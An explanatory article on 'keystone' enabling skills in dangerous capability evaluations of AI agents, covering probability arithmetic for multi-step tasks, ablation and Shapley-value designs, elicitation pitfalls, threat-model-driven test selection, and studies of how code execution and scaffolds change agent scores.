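# Keystone enabling skills in dangerous capability evaluations

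## What a keystone enabling skill is and how to find one

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it on its own. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run them, often before a model's release. They usually cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Some only put questions to a language model and grade the answers. Others let the model run commands, open web pages and write files. In these tests, the model needs subject knowledge, but it also has to read the output of its own code, keep track of what it has tried and notice its mistakes. A few general-purpose abilities like these may limit how much the model can do with all its others. If so, a modest gain in one of them would greatly enlarge the set of tasks the model completes, and an evaluator who tests only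 subject knowledge could miss that gain.

### Terms

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not count a system without this loop as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight, on tasks whose outcomes are uncertain along the way.

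The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it sees) and runs the loop of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and the terms are used so loosely that Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably and distinguishes both from an evaluation harness, the software that sets the tasks and grades the results.

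An enabling skill is a narrow, general-purpose ability that other tasks depend on, such as code execution or self-verification (an agent checking whether its own work meets the task). An affordance is something the agent's surroundings let it do, such as reach the internet or use a shell, the program that accepts typed commands. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word in this sense when it advises test designers to standardise their expectations about "agent affordances and restrictions". An agent with access to a shell still needs the skill to write a command that does the job and to understand the error message when it does not.

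A bottleneck is the step or skill that currently limits success on a whole task. It stops being a bottleneck once it is fixed.

A keystone enabling skill is an enabling skill whose addition raises success across many tasks by far more than other additions do. The term is not standard in AI evaluation. It is borrowed from ecology, where a keystone species is one whose loss changes its ecosystem far more than its numbers would suggest. The nearest established terms are "bottleneck", "enabling capability" and "precursory capability", but each means something different. A bottleneck belongs to one task or one path to harm and may be irrelevant elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses "enabling capability thresholds" for abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. Those abilities are close to the harm itself, whereas running code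 is far from any particular harm. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, without which a certain action would be impossible. But whether a skill is necessary is a poor guide to how much adding it would raise success. Reading the instructions is necessary for almost every test, yet every current model can already do it, so adding it would not raise any scores. Conversely, an agent may be able to finish a task without notes but finish it far more often with them.

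### Why one weak step can matter so much

Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 20% of the time. If the agent must succeed at all five and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is the product of the five rates, 0.95⁴ × 0.20, or about 16%. Raising the weak step from 20% to 90% would increase that chance to 73%, while raising one of the strong steps from 95% to 100% would increase it only to 17%.

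Multiplying any one step's success rate by some factor multiplies the whole task's success rate by the same factor. A step that succeeds 95% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.05 at most, while one that succeeds 20% of the time can improve by up to a factor of five.

Both assumptions affect the numbers. Real failures tend to cluster, because a task that confuses the agent at one point is likely to confuse it at others. In the extreme case, where every step fails on the same hard tasks, the whole task succeeds as often as its weakest step, which is 20% of the time before the repair and 90% after it. The weak step then matters more than it would if failures were independent.

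The weak skill matters less if we drop the other assumption, that every step must succeed. Suppose the agent has a second way around the weak step, which works 60% of the time and fails independently of the first. The step now succeeds with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.4), or 68%, and the task with probability 55%. Raising the original skill to 90% then brings the task to 78%, a gain of 23 points instead of the 57 it produced without the alternative. Evaluators therefore need to look for alternatives before they call a skill indispensable.

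Trying again is also a kind of detour. If one attempt passes with probability p, at least one of two independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², the standard formula given in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026). Two attempts raise the pass rate from 20% to 36% for the weak step and from 16% to 29% for the whole task, with no new skill. Attempts by the same model are seldom independent, so the true figures will differ. The agent also needs some sign that its first attempt failed, such as a compiler error. If the environment provides none, the agent has to check the result itself.

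If the task instead has two weak steps, both at 20%, and three strong ones, the agent succeeds 3% of the time. Repairing either weak step alone raises success to 15%, which looks like a modest gain, but repairing both raises it to 69%. The measured value of a skill can therefore depend heavily on what else the agent can do at the time, which is the main difficulty in designing an experiment to find a keystone.

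### Adding, removing and combining

The simplest experiment starts with a bare agent and adds components one at a time. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, starts with no tools, then adds raw tool access, a better interface for the tools, and finally memory. The gain measured at each step depends on what was added earlier, so a different order could have produced different gains.

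The reverse experiment, an ablation, removes one component from a complete agent, keeps the rest fixed and measures the change in performance. Jarmak stresses that the result holds only for the configuration tested. For example, if retrieving documents helps only when another component shortens them first, removing retrieval shows what it contributes with the shortener present, but not what either component would do alone.

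The two designs can give very different results, as this invented example shows. An evaluator tests an agent with and without code execution, and with and without memory that lasts between sessions. The success rates are as follows.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without code execution | 10% | 12% |
| With code execution | 15% | 45% |

Code execution and memory both look minor when added separately to the bare agent, with gains of 5 and 2 points. Both look vital when removed separately from the full agent, which loses 33 points without code execution and 30 without memory. These losses add up to 63 points, although the full agent is only 35 points better than the bare one. Both sets of measurements are correct, but they differ because the first shows what each skill adds when the other is missing, and the second shows what it adds when the other is present.

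Testing all four combinations measures the interaction effect, which is the part of the gain that appears only when both components are present. If the two gains simply added up, the agent with both components would succeed 10 + 5 + 2 = 17% of the time. It succeeds 45% of the time, so the interaction effect is 28 points. This could happen if, for example, one component lets the agent run experiments and the other lets it keep notes, because an agent with only one of them would either forget its results or have none to record.

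To divide the whole 35 points between the two components, one can average over the orders in which they might have arrived. Code execution gains 5 points if it comes before memory and 33 if it comes after, an average of 19. Memory gains 2 or 30, an average of 16. The shares sum to 35, as they should. Game theorists call such a share a Shapley value, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the modules of an agent. For n components the share of component i is

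share(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of components that excludes i, |S| is the number of components in the set, and v(S) is the success rate of an agent with exactly those components. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before i.

These shares divide the combined gain between the two components, and they are easy to over-interpret. No agent in the table gained 19 points from adding a component. A table with success rates of 10% for neither component, 29% for code execution only, 26% for memory only and 45% for both would give the same shares of 19 and 16, with no interaction. The two tables differ in ways that matter for a safety decision. In the additive table, giving an agent memory alone raises its success rate to 26%, whereas in the original, memory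 alone is nearly harmless until someone connects a code interpreter. An evaluator should therefore report the interaction beside the shares, and preferably the whole table.

Interactions can also be negative, when two components do much the same job. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tests every combination of three tools for translating mathematics into Lean, a language that a computer can check. A search tool added 12.4 points for agents that could not see the compiler's error messages, but only 1.2 points for agents that could. Removing just one of two substitutes causes almost no loss, so ablating each in turn can wrongly suggest that the agent needs neither.

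Testing every combination of components is hard because each added component doubles the number of combinations. Three components require eight, and *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) needed 32 for five. Jarmak thinks that a series of one-at-a-time comparisons is usually enough to catch the first unsupported claim about a component. That seems right for an engineer who wants to remove components that don't help, but less so for someone looking for keystones, because adding components one at a time misses the skills they most need to find, which do little until another skill is added.

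### What spoils the test

Tasks that are too hard produce a floor effect, where the agent scores zero with or without the new skill because some other step in the chain always fails. Tasks that are too easy produce a ceiling effect, because an agent that already scores 97% can gain at most three percentage points. Both effects make a keystone skill look like an ordinary component. Including tasks with a wide range of difficulty helps protect against this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, expects success to approach 100% on the easiest tasks and 0% on the hardest, and treats low scores on relatively easy tasks as a warning that something may be wrong with the set-up.

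A subtler problem is what the evaluator leaves in place of the removed component. Liu removed tool use from an agent and saw performance collapse, but the instructions for tool use also contained the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges that part of the collapse may have occurred because agents had no proper way to submit. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by never deleting a module. Instead, they run each of four modules on either a weak or a stronger model and test all 16 combinations. Their experiment therefore measures, for example, the benefit of planning well instead of badly, which is different from the benefit of planning at all.

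For tests of memory, Jarmak recommends a comparison agent that gets the raw record of earlier work, since an agent given lessons distilled from that work may do better because of the distillation or merely because it has any record at all. Removing a skill can also shorten the prompt, and replacing several agents with one can reduce the number of calls to the model. The test may then measure the effect of prompt length or the number of calls instead of the skill.

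Removing a component can also change the wording of the prompt, which could itself affect the score. Zhang and colleagues kept the role description and general guidelines identical in every configuration and changed only the list of available tools. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) deliberately varied the wording while leaving every capability in place. Rewording moved the score by a point or two out of 75 tasks, compared with a loss of 11 tasks when the agent could no longer archive material and recover it later. This comparison is easy to run, and it answers the objection, which applies to most ablations, that the change in wording caused the drop in score.

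Weak elicitation does more damage than any of these when the purpose is safety. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. In March 2024, METR published elicitation guidelines for measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of later improvement by a thief with a copy of the model, a user with clever prompts, or a member of the developer's own staff. The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and a scaffold that at least lets it reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its context. The evaluator then reads and sorts the failures.

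METR calls a failure a "spurious" bottleneck if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any set of tasks. Examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions and a refusal that a little extra training would remove. A "real" bottleneck has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" fall between these, because fixing the failure on one task causes problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write before the test stops it.

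The evaluator works on these failures using a development set of tasks, and stops once all the major types have been dealt with, or once the five most important have been dealt with and new ones keep appearing. In either case, the evaluator must fix every spurious failure. On the separate test set, the evaluator still corrects spurious failures, by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, by patching over it and continuing, or by counting the run as a success, but leaves real failures uncorrected. The evaluator may treat tradeoffs either way, provided that any attempt to fix them was made on the development set. METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the categories behave as described, and called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

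In one of METR's examples, an agent submits its answer without checking it, though it has plenty of token budget left. METR classes this failure as spurious because a reminder in the scaffold could fix it. So a model can be capable of self-verification, a leading candidate for a keystone skill, but not use it until a sentence in the prompt reminds it to. An experiment that "adds" the skill may be adding only the reminder. This hardly reduces the concern for a risk assessment, since anyone can write a reminder. If anything, it means that the version without the skill was never a fair picture of the model.

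Both sides of a comparison also need equal elicitation. If a team spends weeks tuning its complete agent and then deletes one component without retuning, it is comparing a tuned agent with an untuned one. Jarmak makes the same complaint about comparisons that try hundreds of configurations of an architecture but only one of the baseline.

Evaluators can also confuse having a tool with having the skill to use it. In one of Jarmak's own benchmarks, an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The task had passed every advance check but was useless for the comparison, because both versions of the agent had in effect received the same treatment. METR describes agents that fetch web pages with raw commands even though they have a proper browsing tool. In *OpenVLHarness*, a better interface to the tools improved performance by nearly as much again as the tools themselves had.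 A null result can therefore mean that the tool is worthless, that the model lacks the skill to use it, or that the interface hides it. Evaluators need a log of the agent's tool calls to begin to tell these apart. If they drop tasks on which the agent never used the tool, they should set that rule before they see the scores, or they will end up selecting for the result they hoped for.

A score can also stand out by chance, which is more likely in a table of many combinations. One four-component agent in Liu's study scored 0.254 in a single run of 100 questions, among the best of the 32. Over ten runs it averaged 0.170, below the agent with tools alone and slightly below the agent with all the components. An interaction calculated from single runs combines the noise of four such scores.

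### Choosing candidates from a threat model

Evaluators cannot test every skill in every combination, and for safety purposes they do not need to. They usually start with a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by which steps, and with what help from AI. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain how to develop a test from a threat model. The evaluator first identifies the decision the test will inform, then specifies the threat and some concrete scenarios, then derives the critical capabilities, and finally sets the level at which each becomes dangerous.

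Most threats require several capabilities or offer several paths to the same harm, so evaluators have to choose which capabilities to focus on. The paper suggests prioritizing three kinds: those that are critical bottlenecks for the attacker, those that address the hardest parts of the work, and those that enable substantial scaling. The chain arithmetic shows why bottlenecks and hard steps, which often coincide, matter, but it doesn't account for scaling because it covers only a single attempt. An agent that succeeds 16% of the time has a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A skill that makes attempts easier to repeat can therefore matter as much as one that improves the weakest step, even if it doesn't change the success rate.

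Which skills are critical depends on the attacker. Gekker and colleagues consider software developers without security expertise who attack the critical infrastructure that employs them. General programming is not a critical skill here, because these people can already program, and neither is researching the target from outside, because they work there. Moving from one system to another inside the network is still critical. The critical skills would be different for an outsider. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington research institute, illustrates this with a ladder. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. On this view, an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and an evaluation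 should name the bottleneck that the model removes and the physical and human obstacles that remain.

With candidates in hand, developers use three broad kinds of test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report of April 2025, sets out:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an earlier one that the developer has already judged safe, mostly on standard benchmarks. A lower score on biology benchmarks, for instance, counts as evidence of lower biological risk.
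- A bottleneck assessment tests a particular ability that experts believe stands between an actor and severe harm. If they think laboratory skill holds novices back, the test asks whether the model can make up for its absence.
- A threat simulation assessment has people or agents carry out a substantial part of a scenario, using safe stand-ins for the harmful parts, with and without the model, and measures the difference.

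The report presents these methods roughly as a sequence. If a model is plainly weaker than a safe predecessor, the relative comparison is enough. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer looks for a bottleneck that the model fails to remove. If no bottleneck is left, the developer can use a simulation to estimate the size of the risk. In practice, developers may run the methods in parallel, and the distinction between a bottleneck test and a simulation is not always clear.

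The relative comparison assumes that broad ability is a fair proxy for dangerous ability. The bottleneck test assumes that experts have identified the right step, and the Frontier Model Forum lists several ways this assumption can fail. A model might fail the chosen test and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. It might fail with today's tools and pass with next year's. Or an attacker might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at implementation, to get past an obstacle that stops each of them alone. A simulation avoids these assumptions, but it is expensive and often has to use proxies, and the laboratory or test network the evaluator provides removes some of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

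The Forum's report also says that a model that gains a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, may need separate assessment even if its benchmark scores look unremarkable. It adds that basic computer use or a longer context might need no extra testing if it does not expand what an adversary could already achieve by existing methods. This is sensible, but judging a new ability in isolation can miss what it makes possible in combination with others. In the invented table, memory looked harmless until it was combined with code execution.

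### Three hypotheses

The keystone hypothesis is that a small number of enabling skills account for much of the difference between agents that complete long tasks and agents that do not. It predicts that adding the same few skills will produce the largest gains on many kinds of task, even when the evaluator changes the model or the scaffold.

Under the general-capability hypothesis, nearly everything depends on how capable the underlying model is, and particular skills mostly rise and fall with it. The Frontier Model Forum relies on a similar idea when it says that foundational abilities such as mathematical reasoning correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains. If the hypothesis is right, switching to a better model should improve performance more than any addition to the scaffold, and such additions should matter less as models improve. But correlation alone cannot establish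 the hypothesis, because developers train many skills at once, and scores may rise together even if one skill causes most of the practical change.

According to the moving-bottleneck hypothesis, improving a single skill can produce large gains, but only until that skill stops being the bottleneck. Once the weak step in the five-step example has risen from 20% to 90%, perfecting it adds only another 8 points to the overall success rate. METR's stopping rule reflects the same pattern by allowing for new types of failure that emerge after the evaluator has fixed the old ones. The hypothesis predicts a different keystone in each generation of models.

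Testing the same additions on successive models could help to separate the three hypotheses. Suppose code execution adds 30 points to an older model's score and 3 to a newer one's. That counts against a lasting keystone, but it fits both of the other hypotheses, and it also fits a ceiling effect if the tasks are easy for the newer model. The evaluator would need harder tasks to rule out a ceiling effect, and could then check whether some other addition now adds 30 points. If one does, the bottleneck has moved. If the gains from every addition have shrunk together, general capability is the better explanation.

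## Tools and code execution

Code execution is an obvious candidate for a keystone skill. An agent that can run programs can calculate exactly, sort through thousands of records and test its own code. The effect of code execution is hard to measure because nearly every modern agent comes with a shell or a Python interpreter, and few evaluators test the agent without one. In several well-known experiments on tools, the agents being compared can all run code and differ only in a few other abilities.

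### METR's GPT-4 experiment

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much more capable a model could become after its evaluation if someone put modest further work into it. It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- The "basic" scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, a Bash shell and a Python interpreter.
- "Chat" used OpenAI's own message format and its standard way of calling tools.
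- "All tools" added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, along with better prompts and more robust code.
- "All tools + RM" generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. To make the reward model, METR fine-tuned the agent's own model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

METR ran all four scaffolds on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It also ran the basic scaffold on GPT-4's first public version and on the pretrained model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers, rough numerical estimates and hard science questions. Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the weighted score. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

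On the basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and the June 2023 version 30%. METR attributes a gain of 26 percentage points to OpenAI's further training, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. METR's improvements to the scaffold raised the success rate from 30% to 38%. Each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

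Every agent in the series had Bash and Python from the start, including the one that scored 5%. METR never compared an agent that could run code with one that could not, so its results don't show that tools matter little. It measured what browsing, file editing, vision, better prompts and a reward model add to an agent that already runs code. It reported the effects of these additions mainly in combination, so a harmful prompt could have cancelled out the benefit of a useful tool.

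The raw model's score is more informative about code execution. That model had the same shell and interpreter as its successors but could do very little with them. OpenAI's training supplied much of the missing skill, but it also taught the model to follow instructions, so tool use accounts for only part of the 26-point gap. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and chose some task families because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them, both of which may have exaggerated the gap.

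METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result). Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Even a good deal of work on scaffolding raised the score only slightly in this experiment.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on METR's tasks cannot be compared directly with eight points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

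1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the tool or technique and measure the improved performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the addition would need to reach that improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues use Toolformer as their example for tools. It is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. The underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 21 times as many. Toolformer nevertheless outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it, this ratio is a lower bound on the gain from tools, which Davidson and colleagues report as more than 20. The fine-tuning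 used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could call a translation system. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore ranges from 1 (no gain) to more than 20, depending on the test. This range matters more than its highest figure because a keystone skill should help across many tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so differences in architecture and training data affect the ratio too.

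A very large gain may only mean that extra training does little to improve scores on a particular benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and taking a majority vote over many answers gave a combined gain of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,200,000 on a harder one. They say some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

The measure also fails where a keystone skill would be most visible. A bare language model cannot run a program or open a web page, however much compute a developer uses to train it, so C′ does not exist for tasks that require either. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agent scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent design with another. The measure works best for tools that replace something the model could have done unaided, such as arithmetic or recalling facts.

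It is also unclear how enhancements combine. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when several serve the same task, but had too little data to check. Eli and Joel, two researchers who worked with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and prioritized experiments on how well different enhancements combine.

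### The same model with and without code

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) isolated code execution more cleanly. Its 323 tasks take place in simulated versions of a Tencent video game, music service and meeting planner. A request might concern all the unavailable songs among a user's favourites without naming them, so the agent has to find all of them before it changes anything. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the reference exactly.

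In the standard version, the agent has 25 to 33 product tools for actions such as searching for songs or booking a room, and calls them directly. The other version adds a tool that runs Python programs, which can call the product tools as functions but cannot read the database directly. The tasks, databases and grading are the same in both versions.

With code execution, all 11 models' success rates rose by 3 to 20 percentage points, and the average rose from 55% to 64%. A model's starting score did not predict its gain well. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 69% to 81% and moved from third place to first, while MiniMax-M3 started at 41% and gained only 6 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most, going from 43% to 63%. Zheng and colleagues observe that the models that rose in the ranking tended to use code heavily. Gemini 3.5 Flash routed 95% of its interaction through code, and Opus 4.8 routed 93%.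 As with METR's raw GPT-4, performance depended on more than access to the tool.

Code execution reduced the average number of tool calls per task from 60 to 16, because a short program with a loop can replace dozens of separate calls. This reduction alone could explain a good part of the gain. If an agent gets each call right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 60 calls without a mistake 74% of the time and 16 calls 92% of the time. The actual gain was smaller than this, presumably because many failures come from misunderstanding the request, which code execution doesn't fix.

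Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps more with computation than with reasoning. Code raised success by 10.6 points on tasks that require filtering by several conditions and by 7.6 points on tasks that require exact judgements about limits and thresholds. A larger gain for computation is plausible, but the difference is only three points, and the categories overlap heavily because the average task carries nearly three of the six labels compared.

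The task design may also have favoured code. A model that could run programs wrote the tasks, and Zheng and colleagues discarded those that a weak baseline solved easily. Even so, choosing a better model made more difference than adding code execution. Without it, the strongest model scored 39 points higher than the weakest, about four times the average gain from code.

In E-Bench, an agent without code can still make all the calls itself, but slowly. The gap between agents with and without tools can be much wider when no good alternative exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports scores with and without tools. Anthropic published it in September, two months before *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented the next version. The table shows each model's score without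 tools, then with them.

| Benchmark | Task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read specialised charts | 29.6% → 83.0% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that reproduces a pictured 3D part | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.437 → 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 56.6% → 63.6% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 60.9% → 65.0% |
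| GDP.pdf | Work from dense professional documents | 83.4% → 85.5% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 85.4% → 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the model's shape overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. For Chartography, BenchCAD and GDP.pdf, the model had an isolated computer with the files and standard software libraries, plus an image-cropping tool. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic supplied web search and page fetching along with code execution, so code's share of the 4-to-7-point gain is unknown.

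On Chartography, tools doubled the best model's score and nearly tripled the weakest model's. They also made far more difference than the choice among the three Claude models. Opus 5 with tools scored 83%, while Fable 5.1 without them scored 43%. The E-Bench result was the opposite, but its 11 models differ much more widely than these three closely related ones. Tools probably help so much on Chartography because reading a value off a curve requires measurement, and a model that can enlarge part of the image and compute positions from pixels no longer has to estimate by eye.

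On BenchCAD, a model with a computer can also run the code it has written, look at the resulting shape and correct it. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to this visual checking, so the experiment adds both code execution and a chance for the model to check its own work.

On GDP.pdf, the same tools made little difference. Fable 5.1 scored 0.3 points lower with them, which is probably noise, and the other two models gained 2 and 4 points. A ceiling effect may be part of the reason, since all three models already met more than 80% of the grading criteria. The work also consists mostly of finding, comparing and interpreting passages, which the models can do by reading. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems drawn from recent mathematics papers, Mythos 5.1 went from 91.3% to 93.9%, a gain of little more than one problem. It scored so high without tools that this test can't show much about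 their effect.

These pairs are only weak evidence about whether such gains last as models improve. On Chartography, the benefit of tools shrinks from 53 points for the model that scores lowest without them to 44 for the one that scores highest. The general-capability hypothesis predicts a decline like this, but a ceiling effect would also produce one, because all three scores with tools are within about three points of each other. On BenchCAD, the benefit doesn't shrink. Fable 5.1 gained more from tools than Fable 5 did, although it also scored higher without them.

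### Differences between scaffolds

Once an agent has the right tools, its developer still has to decide how to present them, whether to make the agent plan, how many copies of the model to run and what to put in the prompt. *JustGoal* (2026) found that these choices made little difference when agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors. In its ablations, strong models benefited from knowing which tools were available, but most of the specialised scaffolding around the tools gave no consistent benefit. For example, special instructions for a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, gave no benefit beyond access to the profiler itself.

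*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger data set, which gives a different impression. It covers 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of accuracy and cost on benchmarks for programming, scientific work, web browsing and other agent tasks. The leaderboard typically runs each model with both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark.

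In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so the switch in those cases was equivalent to roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

They also compared the importance of scaffolds and models statistically. In their data, the benchmark and the cost of the run explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold to these two predictors improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

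On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, a scaffold that makes the agent debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. It also changed their ranking so much that a given pair of models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

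Most scaffolds on the leaderboard run on only one benchmark, which limits what the statistics can show. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each benchmark, but most scaffolds still get an estimate tailored to a single benchmark, while each model gets one estimate for all of them. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at browsing will look mediocre, and the statistics will understate how much the choice of model matters on either task. A specialist scaffold may also fit its benchmark so closely that it would do worse on others.

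The data do not show which part of a scaffold helps, since each scaffold combines its own tools, prompts, memory and stopping rules. They also do not show the value of code execution, because the general scaffold, the baseline for most of the comparisons, takes every action by writing and running Python. Gundlach and colleagues note that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls.

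METR uses simple scaffolds to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Sceptics expected commercial coding scaffolds to give longer time horizons, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much effort into them. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own Triframe on GPT-5. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions at each step and rate them before it carries one out.

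METR tested the differences by bootstrapping, which means repeating the comparison on many new samples drawn from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million in case it needed more than ReAct, but the preliminary result barely changed.

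The commercial scaffolds had no advantage, perhaps because their makers designed them mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to a plan after discovering that its solution was poor. METR says its adaptations of both products were still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better.

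Starace (2026) later found large differences between scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which used the same benchmark where Gundlach and colleagues had seen mixed results. He tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. Besides ReAct, he used a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and another that writes a complete plan before it starts to act. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's score at that level varied by only 6 percentage points across scaffolds.

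Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 2 this prediction failed, at least within Anthropic's family, where Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all, at 28 points. This is evidence against the general-capability hypothesis, but it is fairly weak because the size of the gap depends on how Starace handled a technical fault. Errors in Anthropic's interface spoiled many runs with the planning scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

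All three scaffolds could run shell commands and Python, but ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The gap between ReAct and the others therefore combines the effects of planning and tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools and gave Opus 4.7 similar benefits over ReAct, so better tools could account for much of the gain. Tools cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% on Level 2 with the planner, actor and rater but 86% with the plan written in advance, although the uncertainty ranges appear to overlap. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. Writing out a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the planning scaffolds may help less in normal use.

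### Why the results differ

The three studies are compatible because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues took cost into account. METR gave its agents millions of tokens per task and measured only how long a task they could complete. If one scaffold reached a given accuracy for $1 and another reached it for $100, the leaderboard would show a large difference, but METR's measurement would show none as long as both stayed within the token budget.

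The range of scaffolds also differed. METR compared four competent, general-purpose designs, all of which let the model run commands and read the results. The leaderboard compares specialist designs with one general scaffold, and a model's score can drop a great deal if that scaffold suits it poorly. METR's 2024 experiment had already shown that scaffolds can lower scores more easily than raise them, since two popular ones did worse than a very plain one and months of refinement added little. Starace's 28 points may likewise reflect how badly Opus 4.7 did with one version of ReAct as much as how well it did with a planner.

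How much the choice of tools matters also depends on the tasks. METR's tasks lean heavily towards software, where a shell and Python cover most of what an agent needs. GAIA depends on finding information online, so the choice between a browser and a search tool could change the score considerably. Even METR saw signs that different models suit different scaffolds. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

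All or nearly all agents in the three studies could run code, so the studies disagree about what to build around code execution, and their disagreement provides little evidence of the value of code execution itself. The paired scores do provide that evidence. Code execution brought a large gain on tasks that call for exact measurement or trying out a program, a moderate gain on long sequences of routine operations, and almost no gain on reading documents. It looks like a keystone for some broad classes of task and an ordinary component for others.

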